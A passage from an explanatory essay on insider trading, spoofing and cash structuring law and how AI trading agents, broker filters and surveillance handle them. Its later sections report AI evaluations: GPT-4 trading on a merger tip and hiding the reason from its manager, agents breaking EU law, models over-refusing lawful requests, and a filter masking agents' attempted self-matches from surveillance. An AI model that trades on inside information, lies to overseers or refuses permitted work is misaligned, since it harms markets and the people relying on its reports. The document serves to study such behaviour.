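| Cancels the plan after reading the memo and buys nothing | She doesn't need it, because she has made no trade |

The SEC added the waiting periods in December 2022, in amendments published in the Federal Register (2022). The case of Terren Peizer, chairman of the health company Ontrak, shows why. In May 2021, Peizer knew that Ontrak might lose an important customer. According to NASPP, an association for people who run employee stock plans, he asked a broker to set up a trading plan, learned he would have to wait 14 days, and went to another broker. The new broker warned him that a 30-day wait was standard, but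 he went ahead without waiting and sold more than $19 million of stock. He had certified in the plan that he had no material nonpublic information. A jury convicted him in 2024.

An AI agent that manages a plan could easily spoil it by trying to help. If the accountant's agent waits until April 7 because it expects a better price, it has changed the timing, and she may lose the defense. It is also unclear whether an AI agent can be the "other person" who makes the choices a plan leaves open. A plan that fixes the amount, price and date in writing avoids that question because it leaves the agent nothing to decide.

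### How a firm can trade while some of its employees know

A large bank may advise a company on a secret merger while the bank's traders buy and sell that company's shares. If the bank counted as aware of everything that any employee knew, it would have to stop trading those shares whenever it took on such a client.

Rule 10b5-1(c)(2) therefore gives firms a defense of their own. A firm has to show that the individual who made the investment decision was unaware of the information, and that it had reasonable policies, given the nature of its business, to keep the people who make such decisions from breaking the law.

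The usual policy is an information barrier, which keeps the merger team's files, meetings and supervisors separate from the trading desk's. Compliance staff keep a watch list of companies about which the bank holds nonpublic information. Employees can still trade in those companies, but compliance staff check the trades for signs that information has crossed the barrier. If a company is on the restricted list, employees may not trade or recommend its shares.

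### Why a refusal can leak the secret

If a company appears on the restricted list without any public news, traders may guess that a deal is coming. Banks therefore often keep the company on the watch list, which has to stay confidential for the same reason, until the deal is public.

An AI agent makes it easier to guess which companies have secret deals because it will answer any number of questions. Suppose a bank's agent handles orders in 500 companies and refuses them only in the five that have secret deals. An employee could request a tiny trade in each company and identify all five within hours. If the bank also restricts 45 companies for unrelated reasons, and the agent refuses all 50 in the same words, only 10 percent of the refused companies have secret deals. But the bank then loses business in 45 companies it could have traded, and an employee who notices that the agent has started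 refusing orders in a company still learns something.

A bank's agent can give every customer the same answer about suspicious activity reports, since customers can't see whether the bank has filed one. That doesn't work here, because customers can see whether their orders go through. An explanation such as "I've read confidential documents about this company" would be even worse, since it would nearly reveal the deal.

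### Trading in a different company's shares

In 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that a larger company was about to buy it. He bought options on Incyte, another drug company, whose share price rose when the Medivation deal became public. A jury found him liable in April 2024 for what lawyers call "shadow trading", and the judge fined him $321,000, according to Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*. Patterson Belknap notes that the fine was three times his profits.

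The trial judge reasoned that Medivation and Incyte were in the same niche of the drug industry, so news about one was material to the other. The duty came mainly from Medivation's policy, which barred employees from using its secrets to trade in the shares of "another publicly traded company", including its significant partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat says this list is complete and that Incyte is not on it, because the two companies treated different cancers. The trial judge read the list as examples.

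The Ninth Circuit heard Panuwat's appeal on June 11, 2026, and appears not to have ruled yet. Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that one judge called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch", while another doubted several of Panuwat's arguments. Akin thinks the most he is likely to win is a new trial. If the court upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the theory, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*.

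An agent that blocks trades only in the company named in a confidential memo would have let Panuwat's order through. To catch orders like his, it would need access to the employer's policy and a way to assess how closely two companies are connected. It could easily block too many trades, since almost any two companies in one industry have something in common.

### Futures markets and European law

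A cereal maker that plans to buy a large amount of wheat next month can buy wheat futures today without telling anyone, even though other traders would want to know. Futures markets exist largely so that businesses can hedge in this way, and a duty to announce their plans first would defeat the purpose. The CFTC modeled its antifraud rule for futures and swaps on Rule 10b-5, but it generally lets firms trade on information they obtained lawfully. The rule does cover misappropriation, so an employee who secretly buys wheat futures for himself because he has seen the cereal maker's plans may be committing fraud. An agent that places the company's hedges therefore needs to know whose plans it is using and for whose account it is trading, because the secrecy of the plans doesn't settle whether a trade is lawful.

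European law does not require a breach of duty. Under Article 8 of the Market Abuse Regulation, a person who has inside information may not use it to trade if they know or ought to know that it is inside information. The man on the train therefore probably could not legally trade the shares in Europe.

The European rule prohibits using inside information to trade, but courts presume use. The Belgian regulator fined a company called Spector Photo Group after it bought its own shares shortly before publishing news that raised their price. The company said it needed the shares for its employees' stock options. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice held that an insider who trades in shares while holding inside information about them is presumed to have used it, but must be allowed to rebut the presumption. The approach in *Adler* is similar.

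The regulation also covers someone who cancels or changes an earlier order because of inside information. If the accountant had already placed an order to sell and cancelled it after reading the memo, she could be liable in Europe but not under Rule 10b-5, since she sold nothing. An agent working in both Europe and the United States can't assume that not trading is always safe.

### Bets on a military raid

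On a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. According to Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026), the Justice Department and the CFTC first alleged insider trading on such a market in April 2026. They accuse Gannon Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier, of spending about $33,934 on Polymarket contracts tied to the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors say Van Dyke had helped plan the January 3 raid in which US forces captured Maduro, and that he made more than $400,000 on the contracts. He has pleaded not guilty.

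Anyone who followed the news and guessed well could have lawfully bought the same contracts. Van Dyke's lawyers, without conceding that he made the trades, say that all the information was public. They also wanted to argue that he did nothing wrong because he kept the operation secret, as his nondisclosure agreements required. Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026) reports that the judge barred them from telling jurors that this is a defense. Her ruling fits the misappropriation theory. O'Hagan was convicted for exploiting his client's secret, and showing that he never told anyone would not have helped him.

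Another dispute is whether the contracts Van Dyke allegedly bought were swaps or merely bets, and three of the five charges may depend on the answer. Two of them rely on the "Eddie Murphy rule", which bars trading in futures or swaps on confidential government information. Sidley's *The First Prediction Market Insider Trading Case* traces the nickname to the film *Trading Places*. The third charge is commodities fraud, on a theory like misappropriation. Tupikova's *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (2026) reports that prosecutors call the contracts "inherently economic". The judge left whether they were swaps to be decided at trial, and jury selection began in Manhattan on December 7, 2026.

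Other cases are following, including one against Google employee Michele Spagnuolo that may help show how far US law reaches trading abroad, according to Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*. In September, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) described a case against an employee of the accounting firm. A company that checks only its employees' share trades would miss bets like these.

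### When the agent has read the memo and nobody else has

Suppose the accountant has an AI agent that reads her email and can trade in her brokerage account. She has told it to invest her bonus in companies she knows well. The merger memo reaches her inbox at 9:30 and the agent reads it. At 10:00 the agent buys 2,000 of the supplier's shares. She doesn't open the memo until 10:30.

The test in Rule 10b5-1(b) is whether "the person making the purchase" was aware of the nonpublic information. The accountant can say that she made the purchase and knew nothing. A prosecutor could answer that the law often treats people as knowing what their human agents know, or that she was reckless to give one program access to both her work email and her brokerage account. No court has decided whether a person can count as aware of a document because it is in their AI agent's context (the text the model is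 working from when it acts).

The problem is harder for firms, because their defense requires that "the individual making the investment decision" was unaware of the information. If an AI agent at the bank chose the trade, the bank might argue that it meets this condition because no individual was aware. The SEC might argue that the bank can't meet it because no individual made the decision. Without the defense, the general rule would apply, and the merger team's knowledge might count against the bank. Courts have not chosen between these readings. Either way, a bank that let its trading agent open the merger team's files would struggle to show that its policies were reasonable, which the defense also requires.

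How the information reached the agent probably matters too:

- **In the context.** If the memo was in front of the model when it placed the order, the bank should assume that a court could treat this like a trader with the memo on his desk.
- **In memory.** An agent may have summarized the memo last week for a different task and saved a note. If the agent loads that note before trading, the bank is in much the same position, though its employees may not realize it.
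- **Within reach.** The agent could have searched the folder but didn't. Access logs may show this, but the bank would still have to explain why it gave the agent access.
- **In training.** If the bank trained a model on its deal files, it may be unable to show what the model retained.

The bank can run the same AI agent again with the memo removed, which gives it a kind of evidence that Pegram could never have produced. If the agent buys the 2,000 shares in 97 of 100 runs without the memo and in 98 of 100 with it, the memo probably made little difference. In a court that applies the use test, this could be better evidence than a trader's testimony about his own motives. Under the awareness standard it wouldn't matter, because the agent had the memo when it made the trade.

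### Keeping deal files away from the trading agent

A bank could give its trading agent every file and tell it to refuse any trade it has inside information about. The agent might not comply. Apollo Research found that a model given an insider tip often traded on it. Even if the agent refused every time, its refusals could reveal which companies have secret deals. It would also have to turn down ordinary trades, such as an index fund's purchases, that the bank could have made lawfully if an information barrier had kept the files from the agent.

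If the agent can't open the files, it can trade normally, and nobody can infer a deal from a refusal it makes for some other reason. The bank can also prove much more easily that the agent lacked the information, because it can produce a record of permissions instead of an account of the model's reasoning. The barrier has to cover saved memories, search tools and logs as well as the files, and any supervising agent that reads both teams' work and gives the trading agent instructions.

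Separation is harder for the accountant, who wants one assistant for everything. She could use one agent for email and another for her investments, but they must not share information freely. If the email agent tells the trading agent "buy the supplier today", the trading agent is acting on the memo without having seen it. The trading agent should take its instructions from a plan she wrote before the memo arrived, or wait until the merger is public.

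## What automated checks can and cannot detect

Brokers check orders automatically at two points. A pre-trade filter accepts or rejects an order before it reaches the market, using data about the order, the account and the market. Surveillance later searches orders and trades for patterns that deserve investigation. Banks similarly monitor cash deposits after customers make them. These systems catch many mistakes and some suspicious patterns, but they usually lack the instructions, messages and documents that explain why someone traded.

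### What a pre-trade filter examines

In US stock markets, SEC Rule 15c3-5, often called the Market Access Rule, requires brokers to run pre-trade filters if they can trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through their connection (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, sets similar requirements for firms that trade by algorithm.

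| Check | Rule 15c3-5 (US) | RTS 6 (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Rejects orders outside appropriate price limits | Blocks orders outside a set price range |
| Size | Rejects orders above an appropriate size | Caps the value and volume of each order |
| Repetition | Rejects apparent duplicates | Caps the number of messages, and switches off a strategy after a set number of runs until a staff member restarts it |
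| Credit | Rejects orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit | Blocks orders that would exceed the firm's risk limits |
| Positions | Names no separate limit, though credit limits restrict positions indirectly | Limits derivatives positions, which firms monitor after each trade |
| Permission | Rejects orders in securities the customer may not trade, and keeps out unauthorized users | Blocks traders who lack permission for an instrument |

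Neither rule sets numerical limits. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff say that a broker uses its own business judgment to set a customer's credit limit but should be prepared to show why it chose that figure. They also say that the SEC's rule covers market makers' quotes but not futures.

These checks mostly catch mistakes. Suppose a customer with $50,000 asks an AI agent to buy 2,000 shares at about $20. If the agent adds a zero to the quantity, the order costs $400,000 and fails the credit check. If it enters a price of $200, the order fails the price check. If the exchange is slow to confirm and the agent sends the order again, a check for duplicates can catch the second order.

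The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, likewise says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that pre-trade controls exist to stop erroneous orders and malfunctions that could disrupt the market. The briefing's guidance on these controls isn't binding. It grew out of a review that followed a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets.

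ESMA also wants firms to check the total when an algorithm splits a large order into smaller ones. An agent told to buy 10,000 shares in lots of 500 might lose count and keep buying. Each lot would pass the size check even if the total far exceeded the customer's order.

Firms subject to RTS 6 must have hard blocks, which a trader can't override. ESMA recommends adding soft blocks, which warn the trader as an order approaches a limit and require an extra step to continue, such as retyping the order. That step gives a person time to notice a mistake. An AI agent could retype the order instantly without reconsidering it, so when the trader is an agent, a soft block probably needs to ask a person whether to continue.

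Some of the newer AI products clearly fall within these rules when a European investment firm uses them. If an algorithm sets an order's price, quantity or timing, ESMA counts this as algorithmic trading even if a person approves every order. If the algorithm only identifies an investment opportunity and a person decides on the order, ESMA generally doesn't count this as algorithmic trading. ESMA also expects firms to consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they set their limits.

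### What a broker knows about a customer's aims

While the SEC was preparing its market access rule, a commenter objected that a broker may have no direct relationship with the person whose orders pass through its connection, and so can't discern that person's finances, strategy or objectives. The SEC accepted part of this objection in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). A broker may hand some of the regulatory checks to another registered broker that is closer to the customer and has better information about their trading. But the broker with the exchange connection remains responsible for all trading that goes through that connection.

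The customer's own AI agent may be closer still, because it can read the instruction behind the order. But a broker can't count that agent as one of its required filters. The SEC requires brokers to control the filters themselves and rejects technology that the customer built or runs, because customers would then "in effect, police themselves". A customer who wanted to break the law could switch to an agent that didn't object.

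RTS 6 goes a little further into purpose. Under it, a firm that gives clients direct market access should know enough about their "intentions, capabilities, financial resources and trustworthiness". The firm looks at a client's strategies and disciplinary history before granting access, and reassesses the client every year. This tells the firm what kind of business the client runs, so it may know that she is a market maker, but not why she placed a particular bid.

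### Why a filter treats a matched pair alike

The central argument against relying on filters to judge purpose takes two lines:

A rule that sees only order flow gives both members of a matched pair the same answer.

It therefore blocks the lawful case or passes the unlawful one.

In the oil example, the market maker and the spoofer each bid for 50 contracts at $70.01 and cancel 0.8 seconds later. The filter must accept or reject each bid when it arrives, before the trader cancels it. Both bids pass if their size is normal and the accounts have enough credit, because the price is close to the market. The exchange could reject every large bid from an account that also has a small offer in the book. That would stop the spoofer, but it would also stop the market maker from buying back the contracts she needs.

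If the two records are identical, a more capable AI model can't tell them apart either. Adding the customer's balance or past trades helps only if those differ between the two cases.

The rule can instead flag both orders for a person to review. This avoids blocking the market maker, but the reviewer has to guess unless they have evidence that the rule didn't have, such as a chat message, the trading program's instructions or a convincing explanation.

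The same argument applies to cash. A bank's rule that flags repeated deposits just below $10,000 will flag both the baker and the florist. Similarly, the accountant's order for 2,000 shares was affordable and near the market price, so it would pass her broker's filter whether or not she had opened the memo. A restricted list can stop such an order, but only if a compliance officer who knows about the deal has already added the company.

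Filters can still catch some misconduct. They can't distinguish a legal transaction from an identical illegal one, but many illegal orders are also too large, too far from the market price or beyond the trader's credit. A filter can also prevent an act without determining whether it is illegal, as self-match prevention does. This works well when honest traders lose little from the restriction, but restricting cancellations works badly because market makers can't do their job without them.

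### Surveillance and order-to-trade limits

Surveillance has more information than pre-trade controls because it runs after orders have traded, been cancelled or expired. RTS 6 keeps the two separate because different risks need different controls. Firms must monitor all trading through their systems, including their clients', for signs of manipulation. Their systems must be able to replay past orders and produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if part of the process is manual. When investigating an alert, the firm compares the suspicious orders with its other relevant trading. If the compliance staff conclude that the activity is suspicious, they must report it to the exchange or the regulator.

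RTS 6 requires faster monitoring for disorderly trading, such as an algorithm that is out of control, with alerts within five seconds. A runaway program can do a lot of damage overnight, whereas investigators can still build a case against a spoofer the next morning.

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to send surveillance staff immediate reports of executed trades. These reports would show a spoofer's small sale but not the large bid he canceled, so staff looking for spoofing also need the order records. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page for brokers, lists reviews for "potentially manipulative trading patterns" separately from tests of financial controls.

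European exchanges also limit how many orders a member can send for each trade. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2017), they calculate

(number of orders / number of transactions) − 1

for each member and each instrument, at least once per trading session. They also calculate the same ratio using the volume of orders and transactions. A cancellation counts as another order, and a change to an existing limit order counts as two.

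The market maker in the earlier example places 50 orders, cancels 49 and trades on one. She has sent 99 messages for one transaction, so her ratio is 98. A spoofer who places one small order and three large ones, trades on the small one and cancels the large ones has sent seven messages for one transaction, so his ratio is 6.

The market maker's ratio is still higher than the spoofer's when measured by volume. If his small order is for 5 contracts and his large ones are for 50 each, and canceling an order counts its volume a second time, his ratio is 305/5 − 1, or 60. If all the market maker's orders are the same size, her ratio is still 98, so an exchange that used the limit to find spoofers would flag her before him.

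The European Commission wanted the limit to keep excessive orders from causing volatility and disorderly trading. A large volume of messages can cause both, whatever the sender intends.

### What long records and account links can add

The matched-pair argument applies only to identical records, and people with different purposes often leave different records over time. In the oil example, the price dropped on another exchange just as the small offer sold. That coincidence can happen once, but over thousands of orders the spoofer's cancellations will follow his sales much more closely than the market maker's follow hers. Coscia's small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange traded more than 400 times as often as his large ones, a pattern that no single order could have shown.

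Repeated cancellations can build up evidence of spoofing. Suppose, for illustration, that one trader in 1,000 spoofs, and that a spoofer cancels the large order right after the small one trades 95 percent of the time, while an honest market maker does so 10 percent of the time. One such cancellation raises the probability that a trader is spoofing from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. Three in a row raise it to 46 percent, and five to 99 percent.

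This calculation assumes that each cancellation is independent evidence, which is often false. A trader who is equally happy to buy or sell can use a one-cancels-the-other order, a type that the European Commission includes in its counting rules. Whenever one side trades, the exchange removes the other. Investigators learn no more about her purpose from a thousand such cancellations than from one, because she uses the same lawful order type every time. They would need other evidence, such as whether her orders on both sides trade about equally often, which Coscia's did not.

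Long records can help with cash too. In a week when each shop takes in only $12,000, a baker who dislikes carrying $19,000 might make a single deposit, while the florist would still make two to stay under the reporting threshold. If Congress raised that threshold to $30,000, a bank could also see which of them switched to one trip a week. The switch would be some evidence that she had been avoiding reports, but not proof, since she might have hired an armored car that month.

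Links between accounts can also provide evidence. A bank that receives $3,000 from the florist has no reason to notice her, but six banks that each receive $3,000 from her in the same fortnight could see a pattern if they combined their records. RTS 6 only requires a firm to compare suspicious orders with the rest of its own trading. Kurshan and colleagues propose that regulators run AI systems that collect anonymized data from many institutions to find financial crimes involving several parties. To catch the florist, such a system would need to link the six deposits to one person, which makes the data harder to anonymize.

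A link can be innocent. A brother and sister may share an address and trade the same stock because they talk about it at dinner. Surveillance can give investigators good reason to question them, and repeated trades back and forth between them at odd prices would be a better reason than the shared address.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a rule that performs well can produce mostly false alerts if the offense is rare. In an example with invented numbers, a bank has 100,000 customers who handle a lot of cash, and 200 of them are structuring. The bank's rule flags 90 percent of those who structure and 2 percent of those who don't.

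| | Customers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Structuring | 200 | 180 |
| Not structuring | 99,800 | 1,996 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,176 |

Only 180 of the 2,176 flagged customers, about 8 percent, are structuring. The rule is still useful, because a flagged customer is about 40 times as likely to be structuring as a customer picked at random. But a bank that treated every alert as proof would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve. If an analyst spends half an hour on each alert, the bank will pay for nearly 1,100 hours of work, about 1,000 of them spent on customers who are not structuring.

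The bank could make the rule stricter. If it flagged only half of those who structure and 0.1 percent of the others, it would flag about 100 of each, and half its alerts would be correct. But it would miss 100 of the 200 customers who structure. The share of correct alerts also depends on how common structuring is. If 2,000 customers were structuring instead of 200, about 48 percent of the original rule's alerts would be correct. Banks don't know the true number, so they can't easily work out how reliable their alerts are.

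Evidence of purpose can do much more to identify structuring than another rule about amounts. Suppose that half of the customers who are structuring have told bank staff or the bank's AI agent that they want to keep the bank from filing a report, and that 0.5 percent of innocent customers have said something similar, perhaps as a joke or a clumsy question. A customer who is structuring is then 100 times as likely as an innocent one to have made such a statement.

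Among the flagged customers, about 90 of the 180 who are structuring would have sent a message like this, and so would about 10 of the 1,996 innocent ones. A flagged customer who sent such a message is therefore about 90 percent likely to be structuring. The same result follows from the odds, which are 180 to 1,996, or about 0.09 to 1, before considering the message. Structuring customers are about 100 times as likely as innocent ones to send such a message, so it raises the odds to about 9 to 1.

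At a 90 percent probability, about 10 customers in that group would still be innocent, which is a good reason to read the whole conversation before reporting anyone. The factor of 100 also holds only if innocent customers whose deposits trigger the rule are no more likely than other innocent customers to write such messages. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 twice a week may well have heard about the $10,000 threshold and asked about it, which would weaken the evidence.

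Silence about reports is weaker evidence than a message that mentions them. About 4 percent of the flagged customers who never mentioned reports would still be structuring, so a bank can't clear a customer just because she didn't mention them. But that share is small enough that US regulators could reasonably tell banks in 2025 that amounts near the threshold do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report.

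### Testing filters around AI traders

Nandi and colleagues tested filters and surveillance rules together in November 2026 on TradeGauntlet, their simulated exchange. Claude Haiku 5.5 traded in 1,440 sessions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 240. Each session simulated 12 minutes of trading. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its open orders, its trades and the reasons any orders were rejected, and replied with new orders.

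The models had lawful tasks. In some sessions they had to buy 40 lots (the simulator's unit of quantity) at a low cost, and in others they had to act as market makers. Some prompts included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. The researchers checked the orders for three patterns that resembled spoofing and for self-matches.

Every alert turned out to be a self-match. Neither model triggered any alerts while buying. As market makers, both sometimes sent a new order that traded against one they had already placed. Haiku did this in only 3 of 240 sessions without a filter. Sonnet did it more often:

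| Sonnet as a market maker | Sessions with a self-match | Average two-sided fills |
|---|---|---|
| Task only, no filter | 10 of 30 | 22.9 lots |
| Task only, with filter | 0 of 30 | 18.1 lots |
| Conduct reminder, no filter | 2 of 30 | 20.4 lots |
| Conduct reminder, with filter | 0 of 30 | 18.7 lots |

Two-sided fills are the smaller of the quantities bought and sold, so they measure how much market making the model did. Across both prompts, the filter reduced Sonnet's fills by about 15 percent.

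The self-matches look like lapses of attention, since the models had no obvious reason to trade with themselves. The reminder seems to have made Sonnet more careful. It had no detectable benefit for Haiku, which rarely made the mistake anyway, and it reduced Haiku's fills by nearly 3 lots, from about 13. A firm that adds a warning to every agent's instructions may therefore lose some useful trading without gaining anything.

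Most of the filter's cost came from restrictions unrelated to self-matches. It rejected 89 of Sonnet's orders. In 63 cases the model was quoting at too many price levels, in 16 it would have traded with itself, and in 9 it would have displayed too much in total. Self-match prevention alone would have stopped the only violations in these sessions, probably at a much lower cost, but the researchers did not run that comparison with Sonnet.

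### When a filter guarantees that there are no alerts

The table would have shown zeros whatever orders Sonnet placed. The surveillance rule looks for trades in which one account is both buyer and seller, and the filter had already rejected any order that would trade against another order from the same account.

Nandi and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with one of their spoofing patterns. The filter caps the quantity an account can display on one side of the book at m times the market's normal quantity at the best prices. The surveillance rule is triggered only when the account's recent orders on that side total at least k times the same normal quantity. If m is less than k, orders that the filter accepts can never trigger the rule.

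In their tests m was 2 and k was 3. Suppose the normal quantity is 10 lots. The filter lets the account display at most 20 lots, and the surveillance rule needs 30. Once the filter has accepted the last order, trades and cancellations can only reduce the amount on display, so it never reaches 30. (The proof also covers changes in the normal quantity, because the rule uses the largest value recorded when the account placed the orders in the group.)

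A broker that reports no alerts since installing the filter may therefore have learned nothing about its agents, which might have become more careful or might be attempting the same trades as before. The rejected orders are more informative. Sonnet's 16 attempts to trade with itself show that the filter changed the outcome without fully correcting the behavior. If a firm moved this agent to an exchange without self-match prevention, it should expect the self-matches to return.

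An absence of alerts doesn't rule out manipulation. In the tests, the researchers used ordinary search programs to find some manipulative schedules that passed the fixed surveillance rules. In a separate test, they asked Sonnet to design such schedules, and it refused in all 240 rounds. That test covered one model and one prompt, so it is weak evidence of what other models would do.

### The cost to lawful market makers

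The researchers also trained a statistical detector on seven features of each session's orders, such as the share of displayed quantity that the account canceled. It flagged all 2,400 sessions of the manipulative schedules that had passed the fixed rules. But they had trained it on schedules of the same general kind, so this result doesn't show that it would recognize a different strategy.

The detector also flagged 15 of 100 sessions of a scripted trader that acted as a large, legitimate market maker and often replaced its quotes. It flagged none of the 400 sessions of the other four lawful traders, so its overall false-alert rate was only 3 percent. A broker that looked only at this average might be satisfied with the detector, even if one of its most active customers repeatedly had to explain lawful trading.

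A simple ratio of order messages to trades did worse. It flagged 22 of the market maker's 100 sessions and missed about a quarter of the manipulative sessions. Using all the detectors together caught no additional manipulative schedules and raised false alerts to 23. Adding more rules doesn't necessarily help if they all rely on the same kind of evidence.

The fixed rules also raised false alarms. Another lawful market maker triggered them in 34 of 40 sessions when it replaced its quotes every three minutes. With the same purpose and only the interval changed to five minutes, it triggered them in none.

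Blocking orders does more harm to trading than flagging them. One of the filter's settings stopped an account from placing new orders if it had recently canceled more than 90 percent of its orders. In hour-long sessions, the filter with this setting reduced the large market maker's trading by 75 percent, from about 301 lots to 74. The filter also limited how much the account could display, but in a separate test of short sessions, the cancellation limit caused most of the lost volume. Other traders would suffer too, because there would be fewer bids and offers in the book.

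Nandi and colleagues say that their patterns don't estimate intent and aren't a complete legal test, and that their results don't show how accurate the detectors would be in a real market. Only one account in the simulator is under test, so the study can't measure how much links between accounts would help. Both models came from Anthropic, and about 7 percent of the sessions were incomplete because the simulator couldn't read a model's reply.

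The same team also wrote the trading strategies and the detectors, and decided which strategies were legitimate. They could count false alerts because they had given each scripted trader its purpose. A real broker would first have to find out what its customers were trying to do.

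## Tests of AI models when context decides legality

A filter can't tell the baker from the florist because nothing in its data distinguishes them. An AI agent may have access to the florist's notes, but it has to open them, see why they matter and decline to book the deposits. Researchers have tested parts of this ability in simulated companies and markets.

### GPT-4 and the merger tip

In 2023 Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as a stock trader at a simulated firm whose management disapproved of insider trading. The researchers pressured the model to make money, then gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 often traded on the tip and hid the real reason when it reported to its manager. The researchers also varied the pressure, the instructions and the apparent risk of getting caught, and tested the model without the scratchpad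 it used to reason before acting.

The experiment is now often cited as a warning. For example, the 2024 survey *Large Language Model Agent in Financial Trading* describes models that trade on inside information under pressure and invent explanations to hide it, and recommends investigating this behavior thoroughly before any real deployment.

GPT-4 is now several generations old. The experiment also left the model little to work out, because it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading and the tip was plainly inside information. The experiment mainly tested whether a model under pressure would break a rule it had been told about, and whether it would lie afterward. The accountant's agent has to recognize that a memo it read half an hour ago affects an ordinary order for a supplier's shares, and a model that stays honest under pressure could still miss that connection.

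### Routine acts that circumstances make unlawful

*Evaluating Contextual Illegality*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, comes closest to testing that kind of problem. The researchers wrote four corporate law scenarios about routine acts, which were editing documents, trading stock, requesting payment and approving communications. Each act becomes unlawful in certain circumstances, such as a pending investigation or a bankruptcy filing. The researchers gave models lawful and unlawful requests, both in ordinary chat and as agents, and compared the results with a human baseline.

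The best models consistently carried out the lawful requests and refused the unlawful ones. Some of the others refused too many lawful requests. Performance varied a lot between scenarios as well as between models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better than other models.

This is encouraging because it suggests that some models can use context in both directions. But the study's abstract gives no scores for the models or the people, and "consistently" could cover a wide range of accuracy. An agent that is right 99 percent of the time would make 10 mistakes in 1,000 requests, and one that is right 90 percent of the time would make 100.

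The differences between scenarios may partly reflect differences in the law. Suppose a supplier's agent sends a routine reminder about a $5,000 invoice to a customer who filed for bankruptcy the night before. US law generally forbids the supplier to demand payment of a debt that predates the filing, whatever the supplier's purpose, so the agent only has to notice the filing. Editing a document during a federal investigation is a crime if the editor means to obstruct the investigation, so an agent may have to work out why its principal wants the change. (Even an innocent edit can breach a duty to preserve evidence.) With a stock trade, the agent has to consider what the trader knows and to whom she owes a duty. A model might be good at noticing a bankruptcy filing but bad at judging an editor's purpose or a trader's knowledge and duties.

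The models also did better as agents than in chat. This is a little surprising, because an agent focused on a task might be more likely to overlook a legal problem. Agents may do better because they have several steps in which to reconsider, or because a simulated office contains so few documents that the important one stands out. If the second explanation is right, the result is less reassuring for an agent that has to find one memo among 40,000 emails.

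Other tests of agents have had bleaker results. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* describes LARA, a set of simulated businesses in which models can send emails, manage customer records and make phone calls. Each scenario contains instructions that would ordinarily be fine but, in context, require the agent to break the EU's AI Act or data protection law. The post concludes that instructions, statutes and AI companies' policies all fail to constrain the models' behavior.

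This doesn't necessarily contradict the ICML study, because the two cover different laws and LARA's scenarios are deliberately adversarial. In LARA, a panel of AI judges also decides whether the agent took a prohibited action. On that measure alone, an agent that refused every task would get a perfect score.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) similarly uses 600 innocent requests in six areas of EU law, and checks the agent's tool use against a list drawn from the legislation. This is a good way to score an agent because it counts the agent's actions and ignores any reassuring text around them. Neither test covers structuring or market abuse.

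In all these tests, the model has to discover the legal problem itself. A more common kind of test states the unlawful aim in the request. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) uses this approach and reports that, even so, models gave safe answers less than 65 percent of the time for over half of the legal issues tested, in both China and the United States. Current models may do better, but it would be a mistake to assume that they fail only when they have to infer the unlawful aim from context.

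### Trading under pressure in ReguSim

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which provides newer evidence about pressure, tested four models in a simulated market, mostly in late September 2026. A model started each session with $100,000 and made three decisions a day for ten days. The researchers wrote five rulebooks. One, loosely based on mainland China's stock market, bans short selling, stops investors from selling shares they bought the same day, and blocks trades more than 10 percent away from the previous closing price.

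The researchers told the models to seek good returns within the rules, to maximize profit, or to profit while avoiding detection. They also gave them a conservative or an aggressive personality. Software checked every order and rejected those that broke a rule or that the account couldn't support, so the rejected orders show what the models attempted.

| Model | Orders rejected | Orders that broke a trading rule | Decisions that led to a trade | Sessions with no orders |
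|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 8.0% | 15.6% | 42.5% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 11.5% | 38.0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 11.8% | 26.2% | 17.2% |

(The fourth model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, completed too few sessions for a comparable figure.)

Astra has the lowest average rejection rate partly because it often didn't trade, and the averages count a session without orders as one with no rejections. Dividing each model's rejection rate by the share of sessions in which it placed an order gives about 15 percent for Astra, 13 percent for Claude Fable and 23 percent for Kimi. Both measures are valid, but a firm that wants an agent to trade would probably care more about the adjusted rate.

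All three models had more orders rejected with an aggressive personality than with a conservative one. The rejection rates were 14.6 percent versus 3.2 percent for Astra, 28.8 versus 9.0 for Kimi, and 13.7 versus 9.2 for Claude Fable. The models also had more orders rejected when told to maximize profit than when told to stay within the rules. Telling them to avoid detection had no consistent effect.

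The researchers don't present these differences as causal, because the price history varied between the conditions and the aggressive traders were also more active. Even so, the pattern suggests that how a task is framed still matters in models much more capable than GPT-4. The experiment didn't include a secret tip, so it can't show whether these models would trade on one.

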